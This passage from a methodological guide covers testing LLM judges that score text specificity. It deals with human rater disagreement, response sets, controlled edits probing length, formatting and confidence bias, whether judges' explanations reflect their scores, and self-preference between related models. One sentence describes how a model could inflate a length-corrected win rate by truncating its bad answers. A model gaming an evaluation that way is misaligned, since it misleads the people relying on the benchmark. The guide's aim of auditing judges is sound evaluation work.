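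Disagreement between people also limits how closely any judge can match their ratings. Suppose pairs of raters correlate at 0.25, about the level of the Ansible kappas. The average of three raters then has a reliability of (3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 × 0.25), or 0.5. Even a perfect measure of the quality they share would have an expected correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with that average. Qwen3 14B's 0.653 is not far below this. The estimate is rough because it treats kappa as a correlation, but it shows why adding raters can be more useful than looking for a better judge.

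### Finding out why people disagree

Low agreement between people can have several causes, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | A person gives the same text different scores on different days, or gets obvious cases wrong. | Find new raters, or give them more time. |
| Vague definition | Each person is consistent, but they point to different things in the text. | Rewrite the rubric and test it on new texts. |
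| Real disagreement | People understand the rubric in the same way but weigh the details differently. | Keep their scores separate, or let them give more than one. |

The easiest check is to show each person some of the texts twice. Someone who is consistent but disagrees with everyone else probably isn't careless. Including a few texts with obvious scores also helps, as does asking people to underline the details they counted. If two people underline the same details but give different scores, they differ in how they turn details into a score.

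A good model judge can agree poorly with human raters if the raters are careless or unsuitable. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers' median scores barely agreed with experts' scores on the coherence of summaries (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.02) or their relevance (0.06). Two model judges agreed with the experts far better on three of the four qualities. The experts' most common score varied by quality, but the crowd workers' was 4 for every quality, which may be a sign that they weren't reading closely.

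D'Antonio and colleagues' raters may have worked too quickly. They were asked for first impressions and told to expect the whole task to take 10 to 15 minutes, or about 8 to 11 seconds per sentence. But rater A's scores don't look random. On GitHub, they barely correlated with the judges' scores, yet they correlated at 0.36 to 0.50 with three runs of the later version of Ko and colleagues' predictor. Rater A and the judges may have been looking for different things. Nobody scored a sentence twice, so the data can't settle this.

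The sports feedback points more towards a vague definition. The same two authors reached a weighted kappa of 0.60 when they scored how easily an athlete could act on the feedback, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. That comparison covers only 14 pieces of feedback and uses a shorter scale, but the specificity scale is also inconsistent. Feedback that explains a cause should get a 4, but one example of a 3 describes a ball's path as "flat because the release point is too late", so a careful rater could give similar feedback either score.

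In an example from Bhuiya and colleagues, people may genuinely disagree about whether writing an article is a more specific task than writing an essay. A rubric could make them agree by giving them an arbitrary rule, but that wouldn't show that their answer was right.

### When more than one score is defensible

Researchers usually ask people for one score per text, even when the criteria allow more than one valid score, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they show that asking for a single score in these cases can lead a researcher to choose the wrong model as a judge. If people and models choose differently among the valid scores, comparing their scores is misleading.

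Suppose people label 100 texts "specific" or "vague". On 60 texts only one label is reasonable. On the other 40 both are, and people always choose "specific". Here is how two judges might do:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clear texts labelled correctly | 60 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Label given to the 40 unclear texts | Vague | Specific |
| Agreement with people | 60% | 85% |
| Labels that nobody could defend | 0 | 15 |

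The usual test would select judge Y, although only judge Y makes mistakes. Judge X loses 40 points for choosing the other reasonable label.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set, and comparing the judge with those sets. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison for specificity.

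The method would be easy to apply, though. For the argument about the friend who eats your food, a reader using the attribute-based prompt could mark both 2 and 3, and either score from the judge would count as reasonable. In a pairwise comparison, an "equal" option partly serves the same purpose. Bhuiya and colleagues added one after a pilot test, but offered it only to human readers.

Response sets can also hide a bad rubric. If people mark 2, 3 and 4 for most texts, almost any judge will seem to agree with them. A researcher should report how many scores people marked per text, and rewrite the rubric if the number is high. Response sets don't fix careless rating, because a careless person can leave out a reasonable score or include an unreasonable one.

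### Testing the score on known changes and real choices

D'Antonio and colleagues edited 60 sentences to test whether a score responds when someone adds or removes detail, which agreement with people on a fixed set of texts doesn't show. They added detail to 18, removed it from 22 and reworded the other 20 without meaning to change how specific they were.

SpeciTeller's score rose for 16 of the 18 additions and fell for 21 of the 22 removals. It changed by no more than 0.05 for 16 of the 20 rewordings. Added detail raised the average score less on Ansible (by 0.054) than on GitHub (by 0.124). GranuScore also moved in the expected direction on average.

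The edits sometimes changed more than the level of detail. One Ansible sentence fell from 0.960 to 0.127 after an edit removed a file name and a web address, but the edit also removed formatting marks and made the sentence much shorter, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with detail. The four model judges did not score the edited sentences, so the test provides no evidence about the judges.

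In the test closest to real use, SpeciTeller chose among three rewrites of a sentence. With Gemma 4 12B's rewrites, it made a good choice 50 times out of 60 (83.3%), compared with 43 (71.7%) for always taking the first version. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.7 to 21.7 percentage points. Six of the seven extra successes came from requests to add detail. On requests to reword a sentence without changing its specificity, SpeciTeller did no better than taking the first version.

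Using SpeciTeller's scores to choose among GPT-OSS-120B's rewrites gave 34 good choices, only three more than always taking the first version. The interval for this gain runs from −6.7 to 16.7 points. Yet across all 180 rewrites, changes in SpeciTeller's score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with a human reviewer's ratings.

This may be partly because only 51% of GPT-OSS-120B's rewrites followed the request, compared with 76% of Gemma's. Choosing by score cannot yield a good version when all three are bad. Combining the rankings from SpeciTeller, GranuScore and three runs of the later predictor did better, with 38 good choices out of 60. The interval for that gain is again 1.7 to 21.7 points, which excludes zero.

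One of the paper's authors reviewed all the rewrites without seeing the scores or the requests, and rated the two sets in separate sessions. Some of the difference between the sets could come from the reviewer rather than the models. The test also didn't use a model judge to choose between drafts. A researcher who plans to use a judge to pick the most specific of several drafts can run the same test on a few dozen sources by keeping the drafts fixed, letting the judge choose, and having people who don't know its choices compare the chosen drafts with the first drafts.

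## Testing whether the judge responds to detail or to length and polish

A judge can agree with human readers even if it responds to length instead of detail. Detailed texts are usually longer than vague ones, so a judge that only counted words would put many of them in the right order. Word counts did this in Ellinger and colleagues' comparison with human ratings.

Adding an exact date or a street name makes a text longer, so length is partly a fair signal of detail, and correcting for all of its effect would also remove some of the credit for real detail. A researcher needs to know whether padding raises the score, and whether added detail raises it when the length stays the same.

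### A test by controlled edits

The most direct test is to change one thing in a text and score it again. D'Antonio and colleagues did this with three kinds of edit, but on older tools rather than model judges. The table below applies more kinds of edit to an invented text with one exact detail: "A lift in our building broke down some time ago, and I think the repairs took 12 days."

| Edit | New wording | Expected change in score |
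|---|---|---|
| Add empty padding | "This sort of thing happens, and it is worth bearing in mind." | None |
| Replace a general phrase with an exact one | "some time ago" becomes "on 3 March" | Up |
| Delete a number | "12 days" becomes "a while" | Down |
| Add an irrelevant detail | "The building opened in 1987." | None, if only details about the main point count |
| Add a false detail | "after a fire on the fourth floor", when there was no fire | Up, while a separate truth grade falls |
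| Use a more confident tone | "I think" becomes "certainly" | None |
| Add a vague appeal to authority | "Experts agree that lifts need regular care." | None |
| Change the formatting | The same words as two bullet points | None |

Putting in the date and taking out the number both leave the word count unchanged, so length can't explain a change in the score. The added sentences make the text longer, so the researcher should compare that version with one that has the same amount of empty padding, to find out whether the experts affect the score apart from the added length.

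If padding raises the score, the judge is rewarding length. If padding lowers it, the judge is probably grading the quality of the writing, because the text has lost no detail. If changing "I think" to "certainly" raises the score, that suggests the judge is scoring certainty as precision. If adding the building's opening date raises it, the judge is counting details whatever they are about, and the rubric may need a clearer definition of which ones count.

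If the score doesn't rise when the false detail is added, and the judge was given evidence that there was no fire, it may be grading accuracy as well as specificity. Without such evidence, the judge has missed the detail.

If adding the date or removing the number doesn't change the score, the scale may be the cause. Under the improved prompt given earlier, the original text gets a 2, the version with the date gets a 4, and the version without the number gets a 1. But a text that already has three kinds of detail gets a 5, so more detail can't raise its score. The starting texts should therefore score near the middle of the scale.

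One text is not enough to test the judge. With 40 texts, a judge that responds correctly to an edit on 30 of them has a success rate of 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. The researcher should also score the unedited texts twice to see how often the score changes without any edit.

### Judges that stay steady and miss the change

Most tests of bias use only edits that shouldn't matter, so a judge that gave every text a 3 would pass them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter and how often it changes its verdict after one that should. Both rates are needed because a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would get a perfect score on the second.

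One study tested judges on a quality related to specificity: whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits made the claim broader, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others made it more forceful, for example by removing "may". Harmless edits changed the sentence's formatting, word order or formality.

Three people labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if most of the labels matched its intended effect, and they dropped any kind of edit on which the labellers agreed too little. This left 246 of the 288 edits that should matter and 96 of the 190 harmless ones. Seven judges then graded the sentences on a scale. The researchers chose the cut-off for counting a verdict as changed so that every judge's verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

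On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of those that should have mattered. The table shows some of the results:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the finding | Yes | 37.9% |
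| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more or less formal | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56.1% of the changes that mattered, while Llama 4 Scout detected 9.3%. All seven judges were better at detecting when a claim had become broader than when it had become more forceful, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was tiny. Most of the seven were small or cheap models, so a leading model might detect more.

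Removing the conditions of a finding is the closest of these edits to removing detail, and the judges missed it more than half the time. But they were checking for overclaiming, and a judge told to look for exact details might do better. The right response to an edit also depends on what the judge is grading. Removing "may", for example, should change a verdict on overclaiming but not a specificity score.

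Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to pad a sentence without changing its claim. Their generator added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. In 67.4% of the first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, most labellers thought the claim had changed. Asking the generator to avoid such phrases didn't work, but a program that rejected any phrase on a fixed list cut the figure to 10.9%.

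The labellers still disagreed about lengthened sentences. One usually thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. Chen and colleagues therefore left padding and elaboration out of the results, so the study doesn't show how judges respond to either. Anyone testing a specificity judge should have people check the padding first.

In *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), some judges of answers about images also gave stable scores but responded too little to changes that should have lowered them. GPT-5.1 scored between 0.87 and 0.96 out of 1 for stability under harmless changes. But when the researchers blanked out both the question and the image, leaving nothing to check the answer against, it lowered its scores by only 20% of the possible amount. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its scores by 92% of the possible amount, so not all judges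 have this weakness.

### Length bias and its statistical correction

Zheng and colleagues described the problem in 2023 as verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate than shorter ones. They took 23 answers containing lists and made them longer by repeating the list in different words. All three judges they tested rated some of the padded answers as better than the originals, though GPT-4 did so much less often than GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude.

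A year later, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much this could distort a ranking. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, wins 50% of the time against itself by definition. Asking it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

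To correct for this, they fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is:

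length = strength × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The tanh function levels off, so going from 100 words longer to 200 words longer matters more than going from 1,000 to 1,100. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose the model term is 0.2, the strength of the length effect is 0.8, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. If we ignore the instruction term, the answer's chance of winning is logistic(0.2 + 0.61), or 69%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.2), or 55%.

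After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed versions. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models that gain could be chance (p = 0.07). The correction also made it possible for a model to inflate its score by cutting its bad answers to a few characters, so that they seemed to lose only because they were short. In one test, this trick raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a penalty on large length effects reduced it to 12.2%.

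Dubois and colleagues note that their method assumes the researcher wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. For specificity, that assumption is often wrong. If one generator gives three exact details in 50 words and another gives six in 100, the second provides twice as much detail, but a length correction could remove most of that difference. Dividing the score by the number of words would have the same fault.

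Judges also appear to favour longer answers partly because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 compare its ordinary answers with altered versions. Answers repeated three times lost to the originals, and so did long answers full of broad, unrelated points. Detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The detailed answers may also have been better in other ways, but the repeated answers lost, so extra length alone wasn't enough to win.

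A better correction for specificity would include the number of details:

score = a + b × details + c × words

Here *c* is how much the score rises with each extra word when the number of details stays the same. If *c* is 0.01, a text with 100 extra words and no extra detail scores one point higher. The count of details has to be accurate. If it misses some, longer texts will contain more of the missed details, and *c* will wrongly include their effect on the score. Controlled edits avoid this problem because the researcher knows exactly what changed.

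### Whether length bias has gone away

Norman and colleagues reported in 2026 that length bias had almost vanished, with a correlation below 0.011 between verdicts and differences in length for all 21 of their judges. They suggest that researchers using standard pairwise comparisons no longer need to prioritize length bias, but warn against assuming the same for other rubrics and tasks.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges, all of which are also among those 21, and found something different. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

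| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, each figure could be off by up to about 0.28, so only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore recognised missing content without rewarding padding, which is what a researcher would want from a specificity judge.

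Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, and some may have added more than filler, as Chen and colleagues' padding did. If so, part of the preference for longer answers was reasonable.

The two studies can reach different conclusions about the same judges because they measured different things. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers from different chatbots, which differ in much more than length. If the longer answers also contain more mistakes, the mistakes can cancel out the effect of a judge's preference for length, and a plain correlation between length and score won't show that preference.

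The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, even a judge with no length bias would typically show a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. Twenty-one results below 0.011 could be a coincidence, since the judges saw the same pairs and probably often agreed. Or the calculation may have cancelled out a real effect, for example when it combined the two orders of each pair.

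Chen and colleagues trained a simple program to predict people's votes on the same MT-Bench answers from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. It was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a judge often agrees with those votes, its choices probably correlate with surface features too, though not necessarily with length.

The correlations, even if right, were measured with a prompt for choosing the better answer overall. A longer answer can easily be worse, but it usually contains more detail, so a model grading specificity may be more likely to use length as a shortcut. Researchers would have to repeat the padding test with a specificity rubric to find out.

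### Formatting, authority and confidence

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's study. The judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points). On the measure used in the table above, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

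On a sample of 30 pairs, every judge except GPT-4o chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Some of the judges' preference might be fair, because markdown can make an answer easier to read. Asking the judges to reason step by step only partly reduced the preference, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A researcher grading specificity can usually avoid the problem by removing the formatting from every text first.

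*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also describes a "concreteness bias", in which judges can favour answers with citations, numbers and technical terms, whether or not these are correct. This is a fault in most kinds of grading, but a specificity judge is supposed to give credit for numbers and names. An invented citation with an author and a year is still an exact detail, though a false one. "Experts agree" should not get credit, because it names nobody.

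The most detailed evidence comes from judges of answers about images. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) describe a judge comparing two answers to a question about the name of a park in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. One answer correctly said that the picture didn't show the name. The other gave a name and claimed it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, even though the same model had answered that the picture didn't show one when the researchers asked it directly.

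To measure this tendency, they had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. They then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the other. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 percentage points lower on the second kind of pair, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 40.6 points lower.

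After Zou and colleagues made the two answers equally long, the gaps shrank only to 44.6 and 33.7 points, so length was a minor part of the problem. This is mildly encouraging for grading specificity because it suggests judges respond to something closer to detail than to word count. But informativeness as GPT-4o judged it included helpfulness and relevance as well as detail, so the study doesn't isolate exact detail.

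Confident wording can also sway a judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) took pairs of summaries with the same meaning and rewrote one in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. With an ordinary prompt, this raised the share of verdicts favouring the assertive version by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. They also cite a 2025 study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, which found that judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, but people did not.

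Whether the judge rewards confident wording matters when comparing generators that hedge to different degrees. "I think the repairs took 12 days" and "The repairs certainly took 12 days" contain the same detail. If the judge scores the confident version higher, a generator that accurately signals uncertainty will seem vaguer than it is.

### Whether the judge's reasons reveal what moved its score

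The judge's explanations won't reliably reveal these faults. They may describe padding as detail and a confident tone as precision, and a researcher looking for specificity would find both descriptions convincing.

Tapwal and colleagues tested this with five small open models and three prompts. One asked for a verdict and a short explanation. Another told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third made the judge collect quotations as evidence, without allowing it to change them later, and then score the summaries from that evidence alone. The researchers padded one summary or made it more assertive, then measured how far the verdicts moved and how many explanations echoed the edit:

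| Prompt | Shift towards padding | Explanations echoing padding | Shift towards confidence | Explanations echoing confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and short explanation | 4–11 points | 30–55% | 4–11 points | 48–67% |
| List of criteria | 9–14 points | 48–70% | 8–14 points | 50–70% |
| Evidence first | 0–2 points | 15–26% | 0–2 points | 18–26% |

The list of criteria made the judges easier to sway, perhaps because it gave them more qualities to praise in the altered text. Collecting the evidence first made them much harder to sway. Some of that gain may have come from the judge declaring more ties. It declared ties for 82% to 94% of equivalent summaries when they had no labels. A judge that often declares ties is hard to sway, but it may also miss small, real differences. The study doesn't test for that, and it gives no confidence intervals.

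Explanations can fail in the other direction too, by mentioning something that had no effect on the score. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) put errors into good answers and looked at cases where the judge's score didn't fall. GPT-3.5 then searched the judge's explanations for any mention of an error. This caught only a few more of the errors, and in some cases the judge had noticed the error but not lowered the score.

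The judge's explanation therefore needs testing with edits, just as the score does. If the judge quotes "12 days" as a reason for its score, the researcher can change it to "a while" and grade the text again. If the score stays the same on a scale fine enough to show the loss, the quoted detail probably wasn't the reason. If padding raises the score but adds nothing to the judge's list of details, the list is missing whatever raised the score.

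The improved prompt given earlier makes this easier because a fixed rule determines the score from the list of details. A short program can count the kinds of detail in the list, calculate the score, and compare it with the judge's. When the two differ, the researcher can use the calculated score, which padding and tone can affect only by changing the list. If the list includes a phrase such as "it is worth bearing in mind" as an exact detail, a reader can see the mistake and remove the phrase.

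## Grading the judge's own text or a related model's

A judge may grade its own text too generously, which researchers call self-preference. This matters whenever a study compares several models and uses one of them, or a related model, as the judge. Editing a text shows whether a judge responds to padding or polish, but it doesn't detect self-preference.

### Four reasons a judge may pick its own text

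A judge may often pick its own text as the more specific of two for several reasons. The text may really be more specific. The judge may recognise its own writing and favour it, or it may favour a style that many models share, whoever wrote the text. It may also be unable to tell which text is more specific, and guess.

Each made-up judge in the table below compares 100 of its own texts with a rival's texts on the same questions. Human readers have already decided which text in each pair is more specific. In the last column, the researcher replaces the judge's text with another model's text that is also less specific than the rival's.

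| Reason | Picks its own text when that is more specific | Picks its own text when the rival's is more specific | Picks the other model's text when the rival's is more specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better text | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Self-recognition | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Shared style | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Guessing | 55 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

In all four rows, the judge picks its own text in 60 of 100 pairs, a raw self-win rate of 60%. The guessing judge can't tell the texts apart in 40 of its pairs and picks its own text in half of those. Its text wins five pairs it should lose but loses 15 it should win, so its self-win rate is too low.

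Human labels show when a judge favors its own text because that text is better, since such a judge never picks its own text when human labelers preferred the other one. The last column separates self-recognition from guessing and shared style, which affect the grading of other models' text just as much. Unlike a judge that favors a shared style, a judge that guesses also picks the other text in some cases where its own is better.

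Real self-win rates can be just as misleading. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question from 0 to 5 and ranked them, without seeing who wrote them. The table compares each model's treatment of its own answers with the other seven judges' treatment of those same answers:

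| Judge | Self-win rate | Own score minus other judges' score | Places higher than other judges ranked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.02 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | −0.75 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +0.32 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.64 | 0.73 |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges usually ranked that answer first too. Qwen 3.5 122B's answers rarely won, yet it scored them much higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a judge gives every answer low scores, so a difference in raw scores can hide self-preference.

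All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Guessing may explain part of this for the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last. A judge that ranks at random puts every answer in the middle on average, which raises weak answers and lowers strong ones. Guessing therefore can't explain the results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, whose answers ranked first and second. The doctors' review of the answers was still incomplete, so the study doesn't show whether a model or the other judges ranked that model's answers more accurately.

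### From self-recognition to a control group

Zheng and colleagues discussed the problem in 2023 as "self-enhancement bias". Panickssery, Bowman and Feng offered an explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They tested three models on news summaries and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

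Early tests like this one did not establish whether the judge's own text was better. Later researchers added correct answers or outside labels, which let them count only the cases where a judge picked its own inferior text. But a question that is too hard for a judge to answer correctly is often too hard for it to grade as well, so the judge may be guessing in those cases.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this:

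1. The judge compares its own answer with a reference model's answer to the same question. The researchers record the probability that it votes for its own.
2. An outside check decides which answer is better. For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, a program does this. For open-ended tasks, other language models do.
3. The researchers keep only the questions on which the judge's own answer is worse.
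4. For each of these questions, they find answers from other models that are also worse than the reference answer.
5. The judge compares each substitute with the reference answer. Its own text is no longer in the comparison.
6. The researchers subtract the probability of a vote for the substitute from the probability of a vote for the judge's own answer. A positive difference is evidence of self-preference.

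On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. The larger Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 65.4%, 23.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. They report that the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

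The effect reversed on news summaries, the task in the 2024 study. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. Each result rests on only 59 to 173 summaries, and GPT-5, another OpenAI model, decided which summaries were inferior.

The reduction varied widely between judges around the average of 89.6%. On a set of mathematics problems, self-preference fell by 98.76% on average. That average was so high because some judges favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points, down from 54.1. The larger models tended to keep more of their bias.

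The 89.6% may also include effects other than uncertainty. The control removes anything that affects the judge's own answer and the substitute equally, including guessing and a shared style. Roytburg and colleagues support their reading by showing that judges were about as unsure of their votes on the substitutes as on their own answers, but a judge drawn to a style that both answers share could show the same pattern. It is safer to conclude that about nine-tenths of the measured effect did not depend on whose text it was.

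Another way to control for quality is to compare texts that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models that weren't being tested score answers from 0 to 10, then paired answers whose average scores differed by 0.25 or less. They measured how often each of 20 judges picked its own answer, compared with a baseline from pairs that didn't include its own text. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them, according to a summary in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026).

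"Equally good" is approximate here, because the two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on about half of the answers, but the results suggest that self-preference varies too much between models for one correction to suit every judge. Yang and colleagues also found that stronger models often showed more self-preference, so a researcher can't avoid the problem just by choosing the most capable judge. Having the judge compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, which is another reason to grade specificity separately.

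### What a label can do

A judge doesn't have to recognise its own text if the prompt identifies the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of such labels from that of writing style by giving judges no model-written text. Each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

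Without labels, some models seemed strongly biased for or against their own selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. But other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points.

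Next, they labelled some selections as the judge's own and others as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, and the true author made no clear difference. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's.

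The result without labels doesn't rule out self-preference in ordinary grading, because this experiment removed the writing style that a judge might favour or recognise. The label effect carried over to full text. When the ten models judged research proposals, a label marking the proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.12. A label could therefore raise or lower a specificity grade.

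Hiding the author's name leaves most self-preference in place. Ansari and colleagues repeated their test on 200 of the medical questions with the real model names showing. The judges ranked their own answers 1.15 places higher than other judges did, compared with 1.24 places when the names were hidden. Showing the names slightly reduced the bias in this test, whereas the labels in the story experiment created one. The tests differ in several ways, including that Ansari and colleagues showed real names, while the story experiment only told the judge whether a selection was its own.

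### A taste that models share

A judge can favour model-written text in general without favouring its own in particular. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, while people did so in 36%.

The same five models wrote the descriptions and made the choices, so Żatuchin could check whether each one had an extra preference for its own. The analysis splits the share of choices that a model's text wins into four parts:

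share = overall average + appeal of the writer's text + chooser's leaning towards model text + own-text premium

The premium applies only when a model judges its own text. When every model judges every model's text, the premium is the average share for models choosing their own text minus the average share for all other pairs of writer and judge.

Across the three kinds of description, the premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium, so a large one is unlikely for these models, but a small one is possible. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were choosing products rather than grading texts. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on the company's business.

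A judge that favours model-written text might pass work that falls short of human standards, which would hide real gaps between models and people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

If a judge prefers its own output to better human work, the cause could be self-recognition, a shared style or poor judgement. A researcher could narrow this down by having the judge compare the human work with other models' output of similar quality. If the judge preferred that output just as often, the problem would not be specific to its own work.

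When grading specificity, a bias shared across models matters most in studies that compare models with people. Even a judge unrelated to any of the generators could rate their text as more specific than equally detailed human text if it is influenced by the way models write. Switching to another model might not reveal this, because the second judge could have the same bias.

### Relatives and students of the judge

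Using a different model as judge doesn't remove the problem if the judge is related to the model being graded. *Preference Leakage* distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that supplied the graded model's training data. They can be the same model, one can be derived from the other through training, or they can belong to the same family. The bias passes through the training data, so when a model is trained on text that GPT-4o wrote, for example, GPT-4o as judge favours that model's answers.

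This bias is harder to detect than other known biases of model judges. A student model trained on the judge's text can have a different name and developer, so a study can appear to use an independent judge when it doesn't. Before grading small open models, a researcher should find out which models generated their training text and choose a different model as the judge. If the developers don't disclose this, the researcher should report the relationship as unknown.

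*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements to check for family bias. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In nine of 12 combinations of a judge and a related generator, the judge favoured its own family's answers more than both the annotators and unrelated judges did. This happened mostly on overall quality and naturalness.

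Comparing a judge's grades with those of both people and unrelated judges is more informative than either comparison alone. If only the related judge's grades differ from people's, family bias is a likely cause, but if unrelated judges' grades differ in the same way, a bias the judges share is more likely.

### Itemised criteria, the nearest case to specificity

In itemised grading, the judge answers a separate yes-or-no question about each requirement. For example, the judges in *SCORE* decide whether a text gives a supported date. Such narrow questions might seem to leave little room for bias.

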